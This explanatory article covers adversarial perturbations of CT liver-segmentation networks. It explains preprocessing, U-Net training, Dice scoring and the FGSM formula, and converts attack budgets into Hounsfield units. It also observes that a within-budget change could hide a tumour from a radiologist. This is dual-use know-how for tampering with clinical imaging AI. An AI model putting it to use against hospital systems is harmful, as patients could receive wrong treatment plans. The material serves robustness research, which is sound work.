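# Adversarial perturbations of CT liver-segmentation networks and what they show about clinical reliability

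## How a neural network outlines the liver on a CT scan

Liver segmentation means deciding, for every point in a medical scan, whether that point belongs to the liver. Neural networks now do this about as accurately as a second trained person on computed tomography (CT) scans, which are cross-sectional images of the body made with X-rays. The network produces a mask, which labels each point "liver" or "not liver", and hospitals use the mask's outline to plan treatment. However, someone can make the network return a badly wrong mask by computing an adversarial perturbation, a change to the scan too faint for a person reading it to notice. Whether this weakness should lower a hospital's trust in the network on unaltered scans is a separate question, and answering it requires some knowledge of how the network produces the mask.

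### What hospitals use the mask for

Radiotherapy planners need the liver's outline to limit the dose that healthy liver receives. *Fully Automatic Liver and Tumor Segmentation from CT Image Using an AIM-Unet* (Özcan, Uçan and colleagues, 2023) lists the liver among the organs that limit the dose a patient can have for tumours of the chest and abdomen. Correcting a network's contours can be faster than drawing them by hand. *Abdominal multi-organ auto-segmentation using 3D-patch-based deep convolutional neural network* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that contouring five abdominal organs by hand at Asan Medical Center in Seoul took 22.6 minutes on average, while correcting the network's contours took 7.1 minutes, about two of them for the liver. The clinic routinely uses the network for patients with liver cancer, and staff refine the contours.

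Surgeons who remove part of a liver have to leave enough for the patient to survive, and they call the part left behind the future liver remnant. Wu, Rezvani and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning for Future Liver Remnant Segmentation in Colorectal Liver Metastasis*, tested a pipeline that finds the remnant in three steps: one network outlines the liver, a second finds the metastases inside that outline, and a third marks the part to keep. The volume of a marked region, or mask, is the number of points inside it multiplied by the volume each point occupies.

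Physicians also need liver volumes for radioembolisation, in which they release tiny radioactive beads into the artery that feeds the liver. The amount of radioactivity to inject depends on how much liver the beads will reach. *Explainable and Robust Deep Learning for Liver Segmentation Through U-Net Network* (Brunese, Rocca and colleagues, 2025) adds that volumes are used in transplantation and to track chronic liver disease through changes in the organ's size.

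### From the scanner to the network's input

A CT scan is a stack of slices, each usually a grid of 512 by 512 pixels. Stacked together, the slices form a volume, and each pixel, given the depth of its slice, becomes a voxel. *The Liver Tumor Segmentation Benchmark (LiTS)* (Bilic, Christ and colleagues, 2019) describes 201 abdominal scans with 42 to 1,026 slices each, between 0.45 and 6 mm thick. At the typical dimensions of the benchmark's training scans (pixels 0.76 mm wide, slices 1 mm thick), an average liver of about 1,586 ml fills some 2.7 million voxels, only a few per cent of the whole scan.

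Each voxel holds a number on the Hounsfield scale, which measures how strongly the material at that point absorbs X-rays. Water is 0 Hounsfield units (HU), air is -1000, and dense bone can exceed 1000. Soft tissue falls in a narrow band a little above water. The tumours in the LiTS training scans average 65 HU. *Gaussian filter facilitated deep learning-based architecture* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) plots the values for one patient. Most tumour voxels lay between 30 and 150 HU and most cyst voxels between -20 and 80 HU, so the two ranges overlap.

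Most of the scale is therefore of no use for finding a liver, and engineers usually cut it off. They clip the values to a chosen range, setting every value below it to the bottom of the range and every value above it to the top, and then rescale the result. *Spatially Covariant Lesion Segmentation* (2023) clips to between -200 and 250 HU to exclude information unrelated to the liver, and *In-Series U-Net Network to 3D Tumor Image Reconstruction* clips to between -100 and 200 HU, partly to raise contrast. There is no agreed range. Among the LiTS competition entries, the narrowest ran from -75 to 175 HU and the widest from -100 to 400 HU.

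Bayer, Bhat and Maier (2026), in *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation*, clipped CT values to the range -150 to 250 HU and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Within that range, the network's input is x = (HU + 150) / 400. A tumour voxel at 65 HU enters the network as about 0.54, air as 0 and dense bone as 1. Because the range is 400 HU wide, a change of 0.01 in the input corresponds to 4 HU. Some pipelines instead subtract the mean brightness and divide by the standard deviation, so their inputs do not run from 0 to 1.

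Voxel sizes differ between scanners, so software often resamples scans to a common spacing. Bayer and colleagues used 1 mm in every direction. A whole volume rarely fits in a graphics card's memory during training, so 3D networks often work on blocks cut from it, which were 96 voxels along each side in the same study. Other networks take one slice at a time, or a slice together with its neighbours.

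### Inside a U-Net

Nearly all the networks in the LiTS competition were variants of the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) introduced for microscope images. The U-Net is named for its U shape when drawn as a diagram, with one path that shrinks the image and a second that enlarges it again.

The basic operation on both paths is the convolution. For each pixel, the network takes the 3 by 3 square of values around it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. The same weights apply everywhere in the image, so they can respond to a pattern, such as a bright-to-dark edge, wherever it occurs. The output is a new image, called a feature map, with high values where the pattern is present. The network then sets negative values to zero.

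On the shrinking path, the original U-Net performs two such convolutions and then keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. This halves the width and height, and the network doubles the number of feature maps to compensate. If the convolutions preserve the image's size, a slice 512 pixels wide is 32 pixels wide after four halvings, and each remaining position draws on a large patch of the original. The liver and neighboring organs can have similar brightness on CT, so the network often can't identify a pixel's organ from its value alone and needs the surrounding anatomy, which is usually enough.

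Shrinking the image leaves the network with a good summary of what is in each region but a poor record of exactly where the edges run. The enlarging path then doubles the width and height step by step until the image is back at full resolution. At each step, a direct link called a skip connection copies over the feature maps from the matching level of the shrinking path, which still contain the fine detail, and further convolutions combine them with the enlarged maps. *Medical Image Segmentation Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which the same kind of network generalised better when trained with these links than without them.

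At the end, the network has 64 numbers for each pixel and boils them down to one score per class. A function called soft-max turns the scores into probabilities:

p(liver) = exp(a_liver) / (exp(a_liver) + exp(a_background))

If the liver score is 2 and the background score is 0, the probability of liver is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. Networks with only one organ to find often use a single score and a sigmoid function, which is equivalent. Pixels with a probability above a threshold, usually 0.5, go into the mask, so a pixel at 0.51 gets the same label as one at 0.99.

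Many systems then clean up the mask, for instance by keeping only the largest connected piece. Kim and colleagues used a further algorithm that removes stray regions and moves the boundary towards places where brightness changes sharply.

Several variants of the U-Net appear throughout the research. The nnU-Net keeps the design but configures itself based on the training data. UNETR and SwinUNETR replace the shrinking path with a transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of an image. UNETR++ combines the two approaches.

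### Training

Before training, the network's weights are random numbers, so the mask it produces is effectively random too. Training requires scans on which an expert has already outlined the liver, and a loss, which is a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the expert's outline.

Ronneberger and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss. For each pixel, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The loss for the image is the sum of these values, and some pixels can be given more weight. The liver occupies so little of a scan that a network could label everything as background and still be right about most voxels. A common remedy is to add a second loss term that directly measures overlap with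 the expert's mask. Lin and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight.

The gradient says how to bring the loss down. It is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the network, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight - (step size × slope)

Training then repeats the procedure on other scans. Kim and colleagues ran 100,000 of these steps, each on eight blocks of CT data, over three to four days on one graphics card. Their optimiser also rescales the steps, but the principle is the same. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network applies them to each new patient. The calculation that gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight can also give the slope with respect to each pixel of the scan. Training does not change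 the pixels, but attacks on these networks start from those pixel slopes.

### Scoring a mask

The standard measure of agreement between two masks is the Dice score. If A is the network's mask and B the expert's, then

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where the bars mean "number of voxels in" and A ∩ B is the part that the masks share. Suppose the expert marks 100 voxels, the network marks 110, and 95 are common to both. The Dice score is 190 / 210, or 0.90. Perfect agreement gives 1 and no overlap gives 0.

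A segmentation with a high Dice score can still contain visible errors. If both masks have the average LiTS volume of 1,586 ml and the Dice score is 0.96, the network has missed about 63 ml of liver and marked about 63 ml outside it. The score does not show where these errors are, so many studies also report a distance between the surfaces of the two masks, such as HD95.

### The public scans

Much of the research uses one dataset, LiTS, which has 131 training scans with public annotations and 70 test scans whose labels the organisers withhold. The scans came from seven clinical sites. A radiologist labelled them slice by slice, and three other readers checked the labels. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning Approaches for Hepatopancreatic Tumor Segmentation* found that 51 of the 84 studies it covered used LiTS.

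Some other liver datasets in the literature overlap with LiTS. The liver task in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a 2018 competition, uses the LiTS data, and *LiMT* (2025) lists the same 131 annotated scans for both. A smaller set, 3D-IRCADb, has 20 patients, and *Automated liver tissues delineation techniques* (2021) identifies them as records 28 to 47 of the LiTS training set. A network trained on LiTS and tested on 3D-IRCADb is therefore tested on scans from its own training data. Lin and colleagues seem to have done this. They trained and validated a tumour network on 130 LiTS scans, then got a tumour Dice of 0.82 on 14 scans from 3D-IRCADb and only 0.75 on 25 patients from their own hospital. They attribute the gap to cysts in the hospital's patients, which is plausible, but the overlap would also produce a gap.

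### How accurate the networks are on unaltered scans

For the liver alone, recent Dice scores mostly fall between 0.94 and 0.97. On 40 scans held back from training, Wu and colleagues got 0.944 with nnU-Net, 0.969 with SwinUNETR and 0.973 with STU-Net, which other researchers had already trained on large medical datasets. On 21 test scans from a collection spanning 23 institutions, Bayer and colleagues got 0.970 with SegResNet, a purely convolutional network, and between 0.933 and 0.963 with the three transformer designs. *Fully Automatic Artificial Intelligence Liver Anatomy Segmentation* (Chierici, Guzzi and colleagues, 2025), a hospital study from Nice, reported 0.964 on test scans and 0.955 on ten further patients from the same hospital's register.

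These figures are hardly better than the 0.963 scored by the best LiTS competition entry, and there may be little room for improvement. When Kim and colleagues had a second person redraw the livers in their 20 test scans, that person's outlines scored 0.963 against the reference, and the network's scored 0.959.

Networks are slightly less accurate on scans from hospitals that did not supply their training data. LiTS cannot show how much less, because its training and test scans come from a similar mix of hospitals, as Bilic and colleagues acknowledge. *DeepTumorVQA* (2026) reports liver Dice scores of 0.947 and 0.950 for a U-Net on two outside datasets, compared with 0.963 and 0.986 for networks trained on data like the test scans.

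Many studies report only a mean over several organs, which can be a poor indication of the liver score. In the test by Bayer and colleagues, SwinUNETR averaged 0.829 over five organs but scored 0.933 on the liver; the mean was lower mainly because the left kidney scored 0.698. Scores for the same network also vary between laboratories. Bayer and colleagues collected published scores for UNETR on BTCV, another public set of abdominal scans, and found values from 0.69 to 0.89 under comparable training settings. A network's low score under attack is therefore hard to interpret without its score on the same scans unaltered.

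## What an adversarial perturbation is and how one is computed

An adversarial perturbation of a CT scan is a set of small changes to the pixel values that makes a network outline the wrong region. Let x be the scan as the network receives it, y the expert's liver mask, and δ the change. Three conditions have to hold:

- No pixel changes by more than a fixed limit, the perturbation budget ε. In symbols, |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i.
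- The true outline of the liver stays where it was, so y is still the right answer for the altered scan x + δ.
- The network's mask for x + δ is wrong.

A network's mask is never exactly right, so "wrong" in the last condition has to mean much worse than the mask the same network produced for the unaltered scan. Researchers usually assume that the condition about the true outline holds, reasoning that a change too faint to see can't have moved the edge of an organ. They therefore generally score the new mask against the original outline.

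Some studies limit the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) instead of the change to each pixel. The rest of this section uses the per-pixel limit because it is easier to reason about.

### Other causes of a wrong mask

Ordinary problems can also spoil a network's input. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) lists random variation in how the scanner acquires data, a wrong protocol, a wrong file format and an incomplete transfer, alongside deliberate attacks.

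An adversarial perturbation is chosen using the network, unlike random noise, scanner artefacts, and changes of scanner or protocol. Random noise is the most similar of these, because it can be just as faint and leaves the liver where it was. But it is unrelated to the network's weights, so its effects on the network's scores mostly cancel out. Scanner artefacts, such as streaks from a metal implant or blur from patient movement, result from the physics of the scan and are often easy to see. A new scanner or protocol changes the texture or contrast of every patient's images, often by far more than a small limit on perturbation size would allow.

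Editing the anatomy is different again, because painting a tumour into a scan or erasing part of the liver changes the correct reading of the scan. A network that accurately outlines the edited organ has made no mistake.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its design, weights and loss, while in a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing about it. Some attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker can see the network's probabilities or has some of its training data. Mercolli and colleagues think white-box attacks are unlikely in medicine because vendors disclose little about their products. This secrecy isn't complete protection, because a perturbation computed on one network often works on another, which researchers call transfer.

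Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network produces any wrong mask, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, such as an empty mask or one that omits the liver's left lobe. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and a claim that a network is robust means little without one. In most published work, the "attacker" is a researcher testing a network.

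### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it for networks that classify whole images. The network's output is f(x), and the loss used to train it is C(f(x), y). The attacker wants the permitted change to x that raises this loss the most.

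Finding the exact answer is hard, so FGSM uses an approximation. For very small changes, the loss behaves like a straight line in each pixel:

C(f(x + δ), y) ≈ C(f(x), y) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + ... + g_nδ_n

Here g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel i. Each δ_i appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose it without regard to the others. If the slope is positive, the best choice is to brighten the pixel by the full ε. If it is negative, the best choice is to darken the pixel by the full ε. Doing this for every pixel gives the formula:

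x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇x C(f(x), y))

The symbol ∇x stands for the list of slopes with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or -1 (or 0 where the slope is exactly zero). For three pixels with slopes of 0.5, -2 and 0.1 and a budget of 0.01, FGSM changes the pixels by +0.01, -0.01 and +0.01, and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.01 × (0.5 + 2 + 0.1) = 0.026. The third pixel contributes only 0.001 of that rise, but FGSM still changes it by the full 0.01 because the budget applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less would not allow a larger change to another.

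The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient of the loss, as training does, but it changes the scan's pixels to increase the loss instead of changing the network's weights to reduce it. It takes only one step on one scan, which requires about as much computation as a single training step on that scan.

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack library, notes that a larger ε makes an attack more likely to succeed but also makes the change easier for a person to spot. The software can also clip the result to keep every pixel within the network's expected input range. An attacker who lacks the expert's mask can use the network's own mask for the unaltered scan, which is usually close to the expert's. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired mask t and subtracts the step instead of adding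 it, to reduce the loss measured against t.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested one such step on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. That budget would be enormous in a photograph, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after such a change. For a photograph classifier, the same researchers changed the network's answer with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of image it applies to.

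The straight-line approximation is exact only for the simplest models. In a deep network, the slopes change as the pixel values change, so one large step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. Later attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps, recompute the slopes after each, and usually cause larger errors.

### Why tiny changes add up

It may seem odd that changes too small to see could have a large effect on anything. The explanation is that there are so many of them. Each position at the bottom of the original U-Net draws on a patch of the slice 140 pixels wide and 140 high, which contains 19,600 pixels. Suppose, for simplicity, that a pixel's liver score is a plain weighted sum over such a patch:

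score = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + ... + w_nx_n, with n = 19,600

Suppose also that every weight has the same size, m, though some are positive and some negative. To lower the score, an attacker subtracts ε from each pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to each pixel with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by εm, so the total drop is 19,600 × εm.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by ε, each change still moves the score by εm, but about half push it up and half push it down. The net change is zero on average, and its typical size (standard deviation) is εm√n, or 140 × εm. The aligned change therefore moves the score 140 times as far as random noise typically does, although both change every pixel by the same amount.

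With ε = 0.01 (4 HU on the scale that Bayer and colleagues used) and m = 0.02, the aligned change lowers the score by 3.92, while random noise typically shifts it by 0.028. If the pixel starts with a liver score of 2 and a background score of 0, its probability of being liver stays at 0.88 under random noise but falls to 0.13 under the aligned change, which removes the pixel from the mask.

The ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the input. For a score that drew equally on every voxel in a 3D block of 96 voxels per side, the ratio would be about 940. Equal weights are the best case for the attacker, however. If only a tenth of the 19,600 pixels influenced the score, the ratio would fall to 44.

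Goodfellow and colleagues showed the difference between aligned and random changes by training a digit classifier on images with added random noise of ±ε. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training. Training on FGSM images reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Random noise seldom resembles the harmful pattern, so training on it gives a network almost no protection against that pattern.

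### Moving thousands of pixels at once

An attacker only has to change one label per image to fool a classifier, but a segmentation network labels every pixel. A liver cross-section of, say, 150 square centimetres covers about 26,000 pixels at the typical resolution of the LiTS scans. If the network's mask were perfect to begin with, an attacker who only removed liver from it would need a single perturbation that flips about two-thirds of those pixels, some 17,000, to lower the Dice score to 0.5.

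In a segmentation network, the best change for one output pixel may be the wrong change for another, even its neighbour. Goodfellow and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers with several classes, where one perturbation usually cannot align with every class's weights. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so in a purely linear network the best perturbation for one pixel is the best perturbation for the next, shifted by one pixel. If all the weights are positive, darkening the whole region lowers every score. But if the weights alternate in sign like the squares of a chessboard, shifting the pattern by one pixel reverses it, so a change that pushes one pixel out of the mask pushes its neighbour further in. Real networks fall between these extremes.

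Another problem is that FGSM follows the slope of the loss summed over all pixels, and confident pixels contribute very little to that slope. With cross-entropy, a liver pixel with predicted liver probability p has a slope of p - 1 with respect to its liver score. The size of that slope is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.49 at p = 0.51, so a pixel on the uncertain edge of the liver can influence the direction of the step 49 times as much as a confident one deep inside. Edge pixels are easy to flip, but flipping them does little harm to the mask as a whole. This is one reason a single step may understate how badly a segmentation network can fail, and why many-step attacks matter more here than the classifier results might suggest.

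### The Bern liver experiment

Mercolli and colleagues tried FGSM on liver segmentation. They built a fairly standard 2D U-Net with four down-sampling and four up-sampling blocks, and trained it on a public set of CT images from 131 patients with liver tumours. The images probably came from LiTS, which has the same number of annotated scans. On test images the network had a Dice score of 0.857 and a focal loss of 6.29 × 10⁻⁴. Focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to pixels the network already labels confidently and correctly.

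They then computed an untargeted FGSM perturbation with full access to the network and showed the result for one test image. The altered CT slice looks almost the same as the original, but the network's mask, which resembled the expert's outline before the attack, is visibly damaged.

The preprint doesn't report enough to tell how badly the network failed. It gives neither the value of ε nor the Dice score after the attack, and it doesn't compare the attack with random noise of the same size. The later journal version, *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024), leaves out the liver experiment and refers readers to Goodfellow and colleagues, among others, for examples.

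The network was also weak, with a Dice score of 0.857 on unaltered images, well below the 0.94 to 0.97 typical of recent liver networks. A better network might be easier or harder to fool. The experiment is best taken as an illustration that one FGSM step can spoil a liver mask, rather than a measurement of how vulnerable liver networks are. An illustration was enough for the researchers because their main subject was how a hospital can analyse the risks of using such software.

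### Why such perturbations exist

Researchers do not agree on why adversarial perturbations work. Nearly all the evidence comes from networks that classify whole images, mostly photographs and handwritten digits, so applying it to liver segmentation is an inference.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to near-linear behaviour. Engineers build networks largely out of linear operations because these are easy to train, and any roughly linear function of thousands of pixels has the weakness in the arithmetic above. The success of FGSM supports this explanation because the method treats the network as linear. The failure of linear models supports it too. A simple linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under FGSM. Near-linearity could also explain transfer, if different networks trained on the same task all learn roughly the same linear function.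 When a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption directly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of input space and change slope where two regions meet. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every region crossed by a straight line between two images. The line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many regions, typically more than a line in a random direction did. If the linear account were strictly true, both images would lie in the same region. The slopes along the line differed from the slope at the starting image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attack were also more linear than ordinary ones, which fits poorly with the idea that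 too much linearity makes networks vulnerable.

This rules out the strict version of the account, but not a looser one. FGSM uses only the signs of the slopes, so the small changes still add up if enough of those signs stay correct. Linearity may explain how tiny changes add up without explaining why networks come to depend on the particular patterns that attacks exploit.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a second account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain faint patterns that predict the right answer, although people don't use them. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = -1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, and robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. Features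 that are useful but not robust help a network on ordinary images, so training rewards their use, but an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be faintly perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat", so to a person the images looked mislabelled. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63.3% of the time when they picked the false classes at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. They also tried picking the false classes by a fixed rule, so that everything a person could see pointed consistently to the wrong class, and the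 network was still right 43.7% of the time. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also applies to real images.

The finding is hard to explain if perturbations are just quirks of one network. But it doesn't show that all perturbations work this way, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed some from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in one set of weights. Researchers also disagree about whether the faint patterns mean anything to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes Ilyas and colleagues' account, describes them as noise-like and meaningless to people, whereas *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with patterns people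 recognise. In CT, the fine texture that a scanner's software leaves in liver tissue could conceivably play the role of these faint patterns, though none of these experiments examined it.

The third account is that accuracy and robustness conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this for a simple setting in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Suppose, for example, that a network can rely on one obvious feature that is right 90% of the time, or on 10,000 faint ones. Each faint feature averages 0.02 in the direction of the right answer, with random scatter of 1 around that. Each is nearly worthless alone, but their sum gives the right answer 97.7% of the time, so training for accuracy alone favours them. An attacker who shifts each faint feature by 0.04 the other way cuts that to 2.3%. The same shift would not make the obvious feature less accurate if its values are around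 1.

Some measurements on real networks suggest that accuracy and robustness conflict. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites a comparison of 18 photograph classifiers in which the more accurate ones were more vulnerable. But the conflict isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training fails to find it. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, training on FGSM images cut the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a network's error under attack into its ordinary error and a "boundary error", which comes from images that the network gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted change to move them across it. A network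 can therefore have very little ordinary error but a lot of boundary error.

More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that adversarial examples are caused by crowding inside the network. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the overlaps cause little interference, but an attacker can activate many features together until their combined interference outweighs the feature that matters. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more crowding generally went with more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced the crowding. In a real photograph classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether such training reduces crowding, which they had to measure indirectly.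 *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that photograph classifiers often have to distinguish 1,000 classes using a few hundred numbers. A liver U-Net distinguishes two classes using 64 numbers at each pixel, so its last layer has enough room, and any crowding would have to be in earlier layers.

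## How small the changes are in CT units

Researchers who attack CT networks usually set the perturbation budget at 4/255 or 8/255. The 255 comes from digital photographs, where each pixel holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight steps. CT scans have no such fixed scale, so the same 8/255 can allow a change of anywhere from about 1 to more than 60 Hounsfield units (HU), depending on how the engineers clipped and rescaled the scan.

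### Largest change and overall change

The per-pixel budget caps the largest change anywhere in the scan, written ‖δ‖∞. The other common measure is the Euclidean size, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It grows with both the number of altered voxels and the size of each change. If every voxel in a 96 × 96 × 96 block changes by 6.7 HU, the Euclidean size is 6.7 × √884,736, or about 6,300 HU. Raising a compact block of only 1,000 voxels by 200 HU gives almost the same figure, but with 1 mm voxels that would be a bright lump a centimetre across. A Euclidean limit alone therefore doesn't keep a perturbation faint, which is one reason to prefer the per-pixel cap for CT.

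In *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning*, Chen, Bentley and colleagues (2019) instead use the average absolute change per pixel. Their attack combines smooth changes in brightness with slight warping of the anatomy, and its average change ranged from 0.060 to 0.085. They had rescaled each patient's scan to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so these values are fractions of the scan's original standard deviation, which they do not report. A change of 0.074 is 7.4 HU if that standard deviation is 100 HU and about 30 HU if it is 400 HU. The larger standard deviation is plausible for an abdominal scan that includes the air around the patient.

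### Converting a budget to HU

If the software rescales a range of HU values to 0–1, the largest change in HU is the budget times the width of that range.

| Input range (HU) | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| -17 to 201 | 3.4 HU | 6.8 HU |
| -150 to 250 | 6.3 HU | 12.5 HU |
| -175 to 250 | 6.7 HU | 13.3 HU |
| -200 to 250 | 7.1 HU | 14.1 HU |
| -1000 to 1000 | 31 HU | 63 HU |

Ordinary liver networks use several of these ranges. *Detection-aided liver lesion segmentation using deep learning* (2017) clipped to between -150 and 250 HU, as Bayer and colleagues did. *Bottleneck Supervised U-Net for Pixel-wise Liver and Tumor Segmentation* (2018) clipped to between -200 and 250 HU. *Liver Lesion Segmentation with slice-wise 2D Tiramisu and Tversky loss function* (2019) clipped to between -100 and 400 HU and then rescaled by the mean and standard deviation. For an input rescaled this way, a budget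 of 8/255 could mean 8/255 of the clipped range or 8/255 of a standard deviation.

*Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) reports that nnU-Net clips the LiTS scans to between -17 and 201 HU, subtracts 99.40 and divides by the standard deviation, 39.39. *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors* (2026) still uses the same four constants. With these values, a perturbation of 8/255 is 6.8 HU if it is a fraction of the clipped range, but only 1.2 HU if it is a fraction of a standard deviation.

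In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, one of the main attack studies, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) tested budgets from 5/255 to 16/255 on scans they had prepared with nnU-Net's method. They don't explain how the budget maps onto the rescaled input, so with nnU-Net's constants for the liver, their largest budget could be 2.5 HU or 13.7 HU.

Two other studies report their perturbation budgets on a rescaled intensity scale but don't give the original HU range. Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, used budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 on scans rescaled from 0 to 1, but their description of the training gives no HU range. Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*, used budgets of 4 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The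 instructions published with their code refer users to the preprocessing of another network, nnFormer, and also give no range. If we assume a range of -175 to 250 HU, which is reasonable for abdominal organs, their larger budget would be 13.3 HU.

### Comparison with noise and contrast

Random noise in the liver on a routine abdominal CT scan typically has a standard deviation on the order of 10 HU, which rises with a lower X-ray dose or thinner slices. FGSM moves nearly every voxel up or down by the full budget, so its perturbation resembles extra noise. If the scan has 10 HU of noise and FGSM adds 13.3 HU unrelated to it, the total is √(10² + 13.3²), or 16.6 HU. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so the same scanner would produce about this much at 36% of the dose. A radiologist might find such a scan grainy without suspecting tampering. An FGSM change of 63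 HU would be much harder to overlook.

The effect of a perturbation also depends on the contrast between tissues. Fat and lung are more than 100 HU darker than the liver, so a change of 13 HU barely affects the edges where they meet it. But on scans without an injected contrast agent, the liver and spleen typically differ by only about 10 HU, which is less than the budget of 13.3 HU.

Tumours also have little contrast with the liver around them. nnU-Net's constants imply an average of about 99 HU for liver and tumour voxels together in LiTS, while the tumours alone average 65 HU. A smooth perturbation that brightened a tumour by 13.3 HU and darkened the surrounding liver by the same amount would cut this gap of 34 HU to about 8 HU. That perturbation stays within the budget, but it could hide the tumour from a person as well as from a network. The assumption that an attack of this size leaves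 the correct reading unchanged is therefore safer for the outline of the whole liver than for a faint tumour inside it.

### What the display window does

A CT scan holds more brightness levels than a person can tell apart on a screen, so radiologists view it through a window, which is a limited range of those levels. The viewing software shows values below the window as black, values above it as white, and values within it as shades of grey. A common abdominal window is about 400 HU wide. A narrower window of about 150 HU helps radiologists find faint liver tumours, and a lung window is often about 1,500 HU wide.

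A change of 13.3 HU covers 3.3% of the distance from black to white in the 400 HU window, 8.9% in the 150 HU window and 0.9% in the lung window. The same perturbation is therefore about ten times as strong on the screen in the 150 HU window as in the lung window. A printed figure shows only the window the researchers chose, so two CT slices that look identical in a paper may look different to a radiologist who narrows the window to search for tumours.

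### Similarity scores

Researchers often use automatic scores as a substitute for human readers. One is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, x and y:

SSIM = [(2μ_xμ_y + c_1)(2σ_xy + c_2)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c_1)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c_2)]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance and σ_xy is the covariance of the two patches. Identical patches score 1. The constants c_1 and c_2 prevent division by numbers close to zero, and c_2 is usually (0.03L)², where L is the width of the brightness range.

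An SSIM value for CT means little without the HU range used to calculate it. For example, suppose a patch of plain liver has 10 HU of noise, and an unrelated perturbation of 13.3 HU is added that leaves the average unchanged. The SSIM between the original and perturbed patches is 0.67 with a range of 425 HU, but 0.96 with a range of 2,000 HU.

Hanif and colleagues also built SSIM into their attack, VAFA, which alters the frequency content of a scan. The attack searches for a change that damages the mask while keeping SSIM high, so a high SSIM afterwards is partly a result of the search and isn't independent evidence that the change is hard to see.

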